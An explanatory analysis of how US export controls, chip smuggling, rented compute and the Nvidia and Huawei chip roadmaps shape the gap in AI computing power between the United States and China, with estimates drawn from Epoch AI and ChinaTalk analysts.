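# Will the US lead over China in AI computing power last? New chip generations and export control relief

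## What is being compared, and what do the export controls restrict?

Compute is the processing capacity available for training and running AI models. It comes from specialised chips, which companies install by the tens of thousands in data centres. The United States and its allies produce far more of this capacity than China does. Since October 2022, the US government has also restricted which advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools Chinese buyers can get. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, tightened these restrictions several times up to January 2025. Since then, the government has loosened some restrictions and tightened others. How long the American lead lasts depends on how fast each side's chip industry improves and on what the US government lets China buy.

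Chris McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis, that China equals or surpasses the United States in everything AI needs except chips: data, researchers, algorithms, applications and electricity. Plenty of people would dispute parts of that claim, but it explains why arguments about AI policy towards China so often turn into arguments about chips.

### Inside an AI chip

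"Chip" can mean either a single piece of silicon, called a die, or the finished package that a data centre buys. The package of a leading AI chip holds one or more logic dies, which do the arithmetic, and several stacks of memory dies, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which store data and feed it to the logic dies. The logic dies and HBM stacks usually sit side by side on an interposer, a slice of silicon with dense copper wiring. Its thousands of short connections carry far more data than a circuit board could.

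Putting these parts together is called packaging. A logic die can't be much larger than about 850 square millimetres, according to a study of Huawei's chips by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. A designer who wants a bigger chip therefore has to join several dies in one package. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, for example, joins two large logic dies with eight stacks of HBM. Designers can also make a chip faster by using a newer process node, or generation of manufacturing technology. Manufacturers name nodes in nanometres, and smaller numbers mean denser transistors.

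No single company makes an entire AI chip. Nvidia, the US market leader, designs its chips and pays TSMC of Taiwan to fabricate the logic dies. The leading HBM makers are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. In China, Huawei designs the Ascend line of AI chips, SMIC is the leading foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs), and CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, is still building up its HBM production. The Chinese supply chain has also relied on foreign parts. Epoch AI cites a teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, that found logic dies from TSMC and HBM from the Korean companies.

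The two chains differ most in lithography, the step that prints circuit patterns onto silicon. TSMC has the newest machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. SMIC cannot buy them and uses an older type. It can still print finer features by exposing the same layer several times, but every extra pass slows production and raises the cost and the risk of failure. Epoch AI does not expect SMIC to have a process denser than 5-nanometre class before the end of the decade.

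### Counting compute

A country can get more compute from better chips or from more chips, so a comparison should multiply the number of chips by their performance. Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 put Huawei's output at about 1.5 million Ascend chips and Nvidia's at about 5.9 million chips, so Huawei makes about a quarter as many. The average Nvidia chip also has roughly seven times the rated performance, which leaves the total computing power of Huawei's chips below 4% of Nvidia's.

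Multiplying requires a common measure of speed, and the US rules contain one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) defined total processing performance (TPP) as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all the processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate steps a chip can perform, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and running an AI model consists mostly of such steps. The formula multiplies by 2 because datasheets count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the longer of the two numbers being multiplied. Chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers, and multiplying by the bit length corrects for this. For example, 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give a TPP of 4,800. If a chip's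 TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts.

A chip's value in H100-equivalents (H100e) is its TPP divided by the TPP of Nvidia's 2022 H100, about 15,800. Huawei's flagship chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, performs 1,000 trillion operations a second at 8 bits or 2,000 trillion at 4 bits, according to Epoch AI. Either way its TPP is 8,000, so it counts as about half an H100e.

The unit is convenient but leaves out memory, software and the links between chips, which all affect how much of the peak speed a user gets. McGuire notes that researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek put the Ascend 910C at 60% of the H100's performance, though it has about 80% of the H100's TPP.

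That error flatters China. Nvidia's H20, a chip for the Chinese market, shows an error in the other direction. It has about 15% of the arithmetic speed of the H200, an improved H100, so it counts as 0.15 H100e. Yet it moves about 4 terabytes of data a second in and out of memory, against 4.8 for the H200 and only 3.35 for the H100 itself. (The H200, for its part, counts as exactly one H100e, with no credit for memory that is some 40% faster.)

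Memory speed matters so much because it limits one of the two stages of running a model, or inference. In the first stage, prefill, the chip processes the user's whole prompt at once, and arithmetic speed is the limit. In the second, decode, it produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token it has to read the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, from memory again. If the weights take up 40 gigabytes, the H20 can read them 100 times a second and the H100 about 84 times, so the H20 is faster at producing a single user's answer, even though it counts as only 0.15 H100e. The advantage shrinks when a chip serves many users together, because each read of the weights then serves all of them and arithmetic becomes the limit again. Still, an H100e total is a fair first guide to training capacity but a poor guide to inference capacity, especially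 when it includes chips that Nvidia designed to score low.

### Stock, flow and rented chips

Compute figures also differ in whether they measure stock, the compute already installed or accessible, or flow, the compute a country or company makes or acquires in a year. Epoch AI's 4% compares the flows of two companies, so it is not China's share of the two countries' compute. China's stock includes Nvidia chips that Chinese companies bought legally before each restriction and others that were smuggled in, and not all of Nvidia's customers are American. Both countries also have other chip designers. McGuire estimates that Google's own AI chips for 2025 provide about a third as much compute as Nvidia's for that year, and that Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, provides perhaps 12% as much as Huawei. Leaving these companies out probably understates the American lead.

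When production is growing fast, recent output makes up much of a country's total stock of chips. If output doubles every year, each year's new chips roughly equal all those made before. A change in what China can make or buy would therefore show up in its stock within a year or two.

A company can also use chips it doesn't own. The rules up to January 2025 governed where the hardware went and who owned it, but left Chinese companies free to rent time on Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, which is usually called remote access. Rented chips do the same work as owned ones, but the owner or the owner's government can cut off access. Estimates of "Chinese compute" can differ considerably depending on whether they include rented chips.

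### Controls on chips and controls on the means of making them

BIS restricts finished AI chips. It also restricts the lithography machines and other factory equipment, HBM, and foreign foundry services that a Chinese company would need to make its own. Each set of restrictions would be weak without the other. If BIS banned only chips, Huawei could use the best tools available to supply Chinese customers who couldn't buy foreign chips. Banning only tools would hold SMIC back, but Chinese AI companies could keep buying from Nvidia.

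Most of the factories concerned are outside the United States, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies its controls to them through its foreign direct product rules. These bring a foreign-made item under US jurisdiction if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or of a plant whose major equipment is itself such a product. Advanced chip factories everywhere use American tools, so TSMC needs a US licence to make an advanced AI chip for a Chinese customer, although neither company is American. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) set a presumption of denial for most applications to ship such chips to China, although the licence requirement is not formally a ban.

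### The rules from October 2022 to January 2025

The October 2022 rule was the first to cover AI chips for China as a whole, though earlier restrictions had cut Huawei off from TSMC's factories in 2020. The rule applied to chips that met two conditions: a score of at least 4,800 on the measure that became TPP, and a data rate of at least 600 gigabytes a second on links to other chips. The links mattered because training a large model means connecting thousands of chips. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, and its H100 both met these conditions. The rule also introduced the first broad controls on chipmaking equipment for China and required licences for supplying Chinese factories that make advanced chips.

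The rule restricted only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia needed to change only one. It slowed the links and left the speed of AI arithmetic essentially unchanged. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives link speeds of 400 gigabytes a second for the A800 and 300 for the H800, the Chinese versions of the A100 and H100. Sales of the H800 were unrestricted until October 2023, and DeepSeek trained its R1 model on it, according to CSIS (2025). Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, report that DeepSeek used a few thousand H800s and reorganised the computation to make up for the slower links. For about a year, the rule had little effect on Chinese buyers beyond some extra engineering work.

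In October 2023 BIS dropped the condition on links and required a licence for any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, which ended sales of the A800 and H800. To stop buyers from ordering more of a smaller chip instead, BIS added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the logic dies in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more. Below those thresholds, the seller had to notify BIS and wait 25 days if the chip had a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The rule extended the licence requirement to many other countries, because Chinese companies had been buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. The Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned Nvidia that if it redesigned a chip around the new line, she would control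 it "the very next day".

Nvidia redesigned a chip around the new line. The H20 performs 296 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, for a TPP of 2,368, just under 2,400. Its large die, about 814 square millimetres, keeps its density near 2.9, below the 3.2 threshold, so the chip fell outside even the notification band. The thresholds did not limit memory, and Nvidia gave the H20 a great deal of it. (McGuire describes memory bandwidth as a second limit on exportable chips, but neither the 2022 nor the 2023 thresholds restrict it.) BIS did not control the H20 the next day or in the year after.

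The December 2024 controls mainly targeted what China needed to make its own chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) restricted HBM for the first time, on the grounds that China's own AI chips depended on imported stacks. It covered memory with a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, which included every HBM stack then in production. The restriction applied to memory sold separately, not to memory already packaged with a processor, so Samsung needed a licence to ship HBM to a Chinese chipmaker, but Nvidia could still ship an H20 containing HBM.

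The same rule extended US jurisdiction over foreign-made chipmaking equipment. Chinese factories had kept buying foreign machines that contained American technology, or components that could only be made with it. BIS exempted suppliers in listed partner countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, that have the authority to control such machines themselves, so this part of the system still relies on allied governments.

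By January 2025, foundries were the weak point in the controls, because they see a customer's die but not always the finished package. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had found that customers could understate what a chip would do, or order modest dies and have another company combine them into a controlled product. According to McGuire, TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. The existing warning sign, a product with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, missed some chips that were over the limit. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) reversed the burden of proof by requiring foundries and packaging companies to get a licence to ship certain advanced logic chips anywhere in the world, unless an approved or authorised designer, or an approved packaging company, vouched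 for what the chip could do. A companion rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, would have required licences for AI chips worldwide, but the Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025.

Nvidia made no new chip for China in response to these last two rounds, and did not need to, because the H20 was still legal to sell there. The H20 and two lesser designs, the L2 and L20, were the best Nvidia could offer. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the fastest Nvidia chip of 2025, the B300, had 23.6 times the TPP of the fastest one China could buy under the rules in force that January.

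## How much AI computing power does China have now?

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Counting smuggled chips and chips rented abroad would raise the share to perhaps 14%, but that figure is much less certain because nobody has published good data on smuggling or rental.

The 14% figure comes from an attempt to count every chip by its source. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an April 2026 article by Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that China has about 2.8 million H100e out of roughly 20 million worldwide. Zakaria's 90% range for China is 1.8 to 4.8 million.

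| Source of the chips | Zakaria's median (H100e) | 90% range | Included in Epoch AI's 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Yes |
| Smuggled into China | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | No |
| Designed by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | Huawei's only |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | No |

### Chips bought legally or designed in China

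Legal purchases are the best documented part of China's computing power because Nvidia and AMD, as public companies, report their sales. Zakaria's figure of 460,000 H100e includes about 116,000 H800s and about 1.5 million H20s. The H20s add only 224,000 H100e, but they would equal about 1.8 million H100s if compared by memory speed.

Huawei accounts for 78% of the Chinese-designed compute, with about 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs. The rest comes from many smaller companies. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, has sold an estimated 470,000 chips, but they are so slow that they total only 70,500 H100e. Cambricon, Hygon and Baidu's Kunlunxin each add less than that. Zakaria is fairly confident of the number of chips, which he could draw from company reports, but much less confident that they deliver their advertised speed.

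Epoch AI's 5% estimate includes most of these chips and no others. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's official sales to China since 2022 at about 400,000 H100e, adds AMD's, and assigns every Ascend to Chinese customers. Huawei is the only Chinese chip designer in its *AI Chip Sales* database. Applying the same method to Zakaria's numbers gives 460,000 H100e of legal imports plus 700,000 of Ascends, or 5.8% of the world total. The two estimates are therefore close for the chips they both cover, but they aren't independent, because Zakaria took most of his Nvidia and Huawei figures from Epoch AI.

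Adding the smaller Chinese designers' chips and the smuggled chips brings Zakaria's count to about 1.8 million H100e, or 9% of the world total. This covers compute physically in China, whoever owns it. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises an analysis of customs records from October 2026, which similarly found that about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in China, including chips China made itself, and 72% in the United States.

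Rented chips account for the rest of the 14%. Epoch AI credits rented compute to the company that owns the hardware. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that, by this rule, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use, because they rent nearly all of it from cloud companies. The 5% is a better guide to what Chinese AI companies would keep if foreign suppliers cut them off than to what they can use today, though they would also keep the smuggled chips.

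### Smuggled chips

Every estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China starts from the cases that came to light. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Not counting rentals, smuggled chips would make up roughly a third of China's compute at the median and more than half at the top of the range.

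Every smuggled chip leaves a legitimate supply chain and ends up with a buyer in China, so Epoch AI estimated smuggling separately at each end. On the export side, it counted about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, that went missing or went to China according to indictments and press investigations. Two cases account for nearly 90% of that total.

The larger one concerns Supermicro, an American server maker. US prosecutors accuse several of its employees of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers to a front company that passed them on to China. Epoch AI converts this to about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e. The indictment specifies only $510 million of servers that reached China, in April and May 2025, but it also alleges that most of the servers the front company ordered at the defendants' direction went to China.

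The other case is Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion or more, from 2023 onwards. When Nvidia took an inventory of Megaspeed's data centres, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. Epoch AI counts the missing 50,000, mostly Blackwells, as up to 111,000 H100e of possibly smuggled computing power. The gap doesn't prove that the chips went to China, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did.

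Megaspeed's history and ownership also raise suspicions. McGuire recounts in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, less than a month after BIS blocked sales to Chinese-headquartered companies worldwide. It had no customers or experience running data centres, and it ended that year with $5.7 million in cash. It then won a large commitment from Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and spent the money on AI chips. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that Megaspeed has a web of owners who may have ties to China. In December 2026, senators asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, how many chips had gone to Megaspeed. McGuire calls his answers evasive, and the number is still not public.

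To estimate total smuggling from known cases, Epoch AI had to guess how much goes undetected. Its median assumption is that investigators and reporters catch 25%, with a range of 10% to 80%, drawing on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. After adjusting down for false or exaggerated allegations, it reaches an export-side estimate of about 530,000 H100e.

The estimate from the Chinese end relies on reporters' counts of sellers. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors advertising banned chips, and the New York Times found nearly 100. Epoch AI multiplied a range for the number of sellers by a range for the chips each sells in a year, from about 200 to 12,000, and scaled the result up to include buyers who bypass the dealers. This gives about 700,000 H100e. The published figure of 660,000 blends both estimates. The two are close, which is mildly reassuring,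 but the high end of each range is nine or ten times the low end.

Zakaria's lower figure of 452,000 H100e comes from a similar method. For 2024 he used an estimate of 140,000 chips from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and for 2025 he ran his own simulation. Epoch AI assumes somewhat more chips and a larger share of Blackwells, which count for about 2.5 H100e each. Both totals could easily change again. When the Supermicro charges became public, Zakaria's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000.

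Trade statistics can provide evidence of chip smuggling even when no one is caught. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, Epoch AI, September 2026) compares the two countries' records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smuggling would explain the mismatch, because the goods break export rules when they leave Malaysia, but selling controlled chips isn't illegal in China, so the importer has less to hide.

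At the prices in the Supermicro case, the missing $3.2 billion would buy around 180,000 H100e, or fewer if the customs values include a black-market markup. That is well within Epoch AI's estimate for all routes. Adding it to the known cases could count some chips twice, because Megaspeed's data centres are in Malaysia. Trade records also differ for innocent reasons, such as when goods pass through a third country.

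Seizures and records of individual shipments reveal much smaller amounts. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reported that in October 2026 Malaysian officials stopped $12.2 million worth of servers falsely declared as electrical components. Malaysia has required permits for shipping US AI chips since 2025. C4ADS searched open trade data for 2023 to 2025 and found 50 suspicious shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth $13.4 million in total. Each of these sums is less than half a percent of the gap in the Malaysian trade data. These cases show how the chips travel but are little help in estimating how many there are.

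### Rented chips

Rented compute is the largest of the four parts of Zakaria's estimate and the one he trusts least. His figure of about 1 million H100e starts from the overseas clusters that Chinese companies are known to use. The biggest unknown among them is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Zakaria added ranges for projects by Tencent and Alibaba in Southeast Asia and for data centres elsewhere in Asia, Europe and America, then applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered deals. He also asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, but none would tell him.

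*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimates a lower and an upper limit. The lower limit is the total of reported deals, about 670,000 H100e. For the upper limit, King started with the 20 million H100e sold worldwide and subtracted sales to China and to companies that don't rent out their chips, which left 16 million. Subtracting the chips that US AI labs use left 11 million, and further deductions left about 9 million that anyone could rent. Chinese companies would have to be renting all of these to reach the upper limit, and King thinks the true figure is probably near the lower one. The best available guess seems to be between 0.7 and 1 million H100e.

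These chips include Blackwells, which are better than anything Chinese companies can legally buy. Zakaria doubts that Chinese companies can use them for large training runs because of latency, the delay in sending data over long distances. Latency would prevent the companies from joining scattered data centres into one cluster, but it wouldn't matter much for a run inside a single large site, where nearly all the traffic is between nearby chips. China's rules on sending user data abroad may be a bigger obstacle.

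Smuggled chips can be hard to distinguish from rented ones. If Alibaba uses the 86,000 chips that Nvidia found in Megaspeed's data centres, those count as rented, but the 50,000 that Nvidia didn't find may count as smuggled. A US rule from November 2026 restricts large rentals. Anyone comparing the two countries should subtract the rented chips from the US total, since US companies own many of them.

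### A check from the demand side

Nick Corvino, also writing for ChinaTalk, instead estimated the total from how much compute China's AI services need, and also got 2.8 million H100e. Corvino and Zakaria compared numbers only after both had finished.

Corvino starts with inference, estimating that chatbots, business software, video generation, recommendation systems and surveillance in China together keep 237,000 H100e running around the clock. Businesses that connect their own software to AI models use the most, about 50,000, while some 300 million casual users together need only about 1,000. Corvino assumes that chips serving users are busy 55% of the time, which implies 431,000 H100e installed.

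Training needs a separate calculation because it comes in bursts. DeepSeek disclosed that the final training run of its V3 model took 2.788 million H800 chip-hours. Corvino raised this by half for likely underreporting and scaled it up to cover some 20 Chinese developers. The result, 298 million H100e-hours a year, would need about 128,000 H100e if training clusters run for four months a year at 80% utilisation. Adding inference brings the minimum to about 558,000 H100e.

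The last step is to divide by 20%, the share of all the chips China has ever bought that Corvino assumes are working at a given moment. The others are in transit, awaiting installation, between training runs or in reserve. This multiplies the total by five. At 10% the answer would be 5.6 million, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million. Corvino bases the 20% on conversations and on the range that others commonly propose, and acknowledges that the result is very sensitive to it.

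The last step also seems to count some idle time twice. The 558,000 already includes chips waiting for users and clusters between training runs. If only a fifth of China's chips are working at any moment, the calculation should divide the average computing power in use, about 271,000 H100e, by one fifth. The total is then about 1.4 million, half the published figure. Corvino's analysis makes it unlikely that Zakaria is wrong by a factor of ten, but it is mostly luck that their estimates match so closely.

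### The largest sites in 2026

These totals are from around the end of 2025, and the world has added much more compute since then. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the world's total stock grew at the same pace in 2026, it is now near 50 million H100e. Chinese companies would have had to add about 1.5 million H100e in a year to keep a 5% share, and Epoch AI found that their share was already falling before then.

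China's stock has grown too. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026. That is 257,000 more than Zakaria counted, and these extra chips add about 200,000 H100e. They mainly study the campus Huawei has built at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China.

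Huawei hasn't said how many chips are there, so Cottier and Bye estimated the number from satellite images. They identified the cooling units on each building and calculated how much heat the units could remove, which indicates how much power the servers can draw. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts. Three appeared to be running, since one image showed vapour over a cooling tower and others showed blurred fan blades.

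Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page estimates that the three buildings have 170 megawatts in use, after allowing for a reported 76% rack occupancy in the area. Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei filled each building with the chips it was selling four months earlier. This gives about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, or 81,000 H100e. Their 90% range is 36,000 to 141,000.

The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much compute as Horinger. It has around 1.1 million H100e, about as much as Epoch AI credited to all Chinese companies together at the end of 2025. Horinger's third AI building opened in August 2026, bringing the campus to roughly the size of the world's largest site in August 2024, which Epoch AI puts at 80,000 H100e. Since August 2024, the compute at the world's largest site has doubled every seven months. Epoch AI expects Horinger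 to reach only 141,000 H100e by early 2028.

A Chinese site larger than Horinger could have gone unnoticed. Cottier and Bye searched the main data-centre regions and found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. These are Huawei's campus at Wuhu and a site run by the data-centre company VNET in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia. Federal Reserve (2026) staff, who used Epoch AI's earlier data on verified clusters, treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because so little information is public. Horinger holds less than 5% of the compute that Zakaria counts inside China, so most of the country's chips must be spread over many other sites.

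Chinese AI companies are also building clusters from domestic chips. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026), DeepSeek intends to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a site it is building. Each counts as about half an H100e, so the cluster would equal about 80,000 H100e, the same as Horinger today. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* discusses a claim by Meituan, a food-delivery company, that it trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Even if all of those were 910Cs, they would equal only about 38,000 H100e.

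### Official Chinese totals

The Chinese government publishes its own totals. One official speech, which a reader cited in response to Zakaria's article, put the country's AI compute at 1,590 exaflops at the end of 2025. An exaflop is a billion billion operations a second.

The official total is hard to interpret without knowing the bit length of the operations. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and half as many at 16, so the total equals about 800,000 H100e if it is measured in 8-bit operations and 1.6 million if it is measured in 16-bit ones.

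Inner Mongolia offers a rough way to tell which is more likely. People's Daily Online's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026) gives the region's capacity as 363 exaflops in August 2026. Horinger has about 160 exaflops at 8 bits by Epoch AI's estimate, and VNET's site in Ulanqab probably has at least as much. If the regional total were in 8-bit operations, these two sites would account for nearly 90% of it, which is hard to believe because the region has many data centres. At 16 bits, the two sites' capacity would be half as large, and they would account for a more plausible 44%.

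If the national total is measured in 16-bit operations, it equals 1.6 million H100e, close to the 1.8 million that Zakaria's count places inside China. This is weak support for that count at best. The official total might include older chips and ordinary processors that Zakaria left out, or finished buildings whose racks are still partly empty. It presumably excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and it is unclear how many smuggled chips their owners have reported.

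## How much better is each new US chip than its Chinese rival?

Nvidia and Huawei publish their plans years ahead, so analysts can compare chips that don't exist yet. The table shows the two roadmaps as of early December 2026.

| Chip | Date | Speed (TPP) | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Manufacturing process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell) | 2025 | 54,000 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | TSMC, 4 nm class |
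| Nvidia Rubin | Second half of 2026 | about 140,000 | 8 stacks of HBM4 | 22 TB/s | TSMC N3P, 3 nm class |
| Nvidia Rubin Ultra | 2028, after a reported delay | about 150,000 (140,000 to 280,000) | about 256 GB (192 GB to 1 TB) | about 31 TB/s (22 to 41) | TSMC, 3 nm class |
| Nvidia Feynman | 2028 | not announced | not announced | not announced | TSMC A16, 1.6 nm class, stacked |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2025 | 12,000 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | 7 nm class |
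| Huawei Ascend 950PR | Early 2026 | 8,000 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | SMIC N+3, 7 nm class |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 8,000 | 144 GB | 4 TB/s | SMIC N+3 |
| Huawei Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 | 16,000 | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s | SMIC N+3 |
| Huawei Ascend 970 | Late 2028 | 32,000 | 288 GB | 14.4 TB/s | probably SMIC N+4, 5–7 nm class |

Most of these figures come from Epoch AI, which had to estimate the Rubin Ultra's. Rubin's TPP follows from the ratios Epoch AI gives between Nvidia's chips and Huawei's. *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达* (李, 2026), an article on Huawei's annual conference in September 2026, gives the 960DT's speed. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) gives its memory, and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* gives the 970's. Huawei splits the 950 and 960 generations into a PR version for prefill and a DT version, with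 faster memory, for decode and training.

### How wide the gap is and where it is heading

In December 2025 McGuire forecast that Nvidia's best chip, then about five times as fast as Huawei's, would be 17 times as fast by the second half of 2027. Epoch AI later put Nvidia's B300 at 6.75 times the speed of Huawei's 950 and expected the ratio to reach about 17.5 in 2027.

Both roadmaps have changed since then. Huawei has moved the 960DT forward by three quarters, to the first quarter of 2027, according to 财经网's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026) and Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*. Nvidia's Rubin Ultra has reportedly slipped from 2027 to 2028. Dividing the TPP figures in the roadmap table now gives these ratios:

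| Period | Nvidia chip | Huawei chip | Nvidia's speed advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | B300 | 910C | 4.5 times |
| Most of 2026 | B300 | 950 | 6.75 times |
| End of 2026 | Rubin | 950 | 17.5 times |
| From early 2027 | Rubin | 960DT | about 9 times |
| End of 2028, if Feynman is late | Rubin Ultra | 970 | about 5 times |

The gap therefore reached 17.5 a year early, when Nvidia began shipping Rubin in volume, and it will roughly halve in 2027 if Huawei keeps to its new dates. That is uncertain, because Huawei has promised only that the 960DT will be ready in early 2027, and Peddie notes that Huawei admits supply can't keep up with demand.

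After 2027, the gap depends mostly on how fast Nvidia's Feynman chip is. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips has doubled every 1.43 years. At that pace, a chip two years newer than Rubin would be about 2.6 times as fast as Rubin and nearly 12 times as fast as the 970. Feynman would have to be four times as fast as Rubin to bring the ratio back to 17.5.

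The lag in years is a steadier measure than the ratio, which jumps whenever either company releases a chip. Huawei's Ascend 950 has half the speed of Nvidia's H100 from 2022. The Ascend 970, due in late 2028, should be the first Huawei chip to come close to Nvidia's B200 from late 2024. Huawei is about four years behind now and, if both companies keep to their plans, will be about as far behind in 2028.

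The ratios also depend on how many bits the chips use for each number. For Nvidia's newest chips, TPP reflects their speed at 4 bits. At 8 bits the B300 is only about five times as fast as the 950, according to Tech Buzz China. At 16 bits the gap was smaller still in mid-2025. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) put the B200 at three times the speed of the 910C and described Chinese hardware as catching up. Some of Nvidia's recent progress therefore comes from doing less precise arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that mixing number lengths nearly doubles the apparent rate of improvement. Developers can often run a finished model at 4 bits, but DeepSeek trains its models at 8, so the 8-bit ratio is probably the better guide for training.

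### Why the Ascend 950 is slower than the 910C

The 950 has two-thirds of the TPP of the 910C, the chip it replaces, mainly because it contains much less silicon. The 910C has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and the 950 has two of about 400. The 950 has about 10% more TPP per square millimetre.

Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the dies to improve the yield, which is the share of dies that work. Defects land on a silicon wafer more or less at random, so a large die is more likely to catch one. In the simplest model, the yield falls exponentially with area:

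yield = e^(−D × A)

Here D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI illustrates this with the processor in Huawei's phones, a die of 137 square millimetres. If 70% of those dies work, the same defect density would leave only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies working. The formula gives about 18% for a die the size of the 910C's and 35% for one the size of the 950's, so the smaller design would yield about twice as much working silicon from every wafer. The 70% is only an assumption, and designers can save some faulty dies by switching off the damaged parts. Even so, Huawei clearly gave up speed per chip to get more chips.

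Huawei didn't have to make this choice with the 910C, because TSMC fabricated many of those dies. McGuire thinks the drop in speed may mean that SMIC was struggling and had made few or none of the earlier Ascend dies. This fits Epoch AI's explanation, since poor yields at SMIC would push Huawei towards smaller dies.

In other respects the 950 is a clear improvement. It can calculate with 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point numbers, while DeepSeek had to convert its models to 8-bit integers to run them on the 910C. Tech Buzz China estimates that the 950DT uses about a third as much energy per generated token as the 910C. Huawei also used some of the smaller die for circuits that support the programming style of Nvidia's chips, which should make it easier to move software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's.

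### Why Nvidia's gains compound

Denser transistors, larger dies and more dies per package each multiply a chip's transistor count, so a chip with twice the density and twice the area has four times as many transistors.

Nvidia's chips have about twice the transistor density of their Chinese rivals. TSMC's N3P process, which Nvidia uses for Rubin, fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the N+3 process of China's SMIC fits 113 million. Epoch AI expects the ratio to stay near two through 2030 because both foundries are improving. TSMC plans to start production on A16 by 2028 and on a still denser process by 2029, while SMIC's next process, N+4, should increase density by only about 20%.

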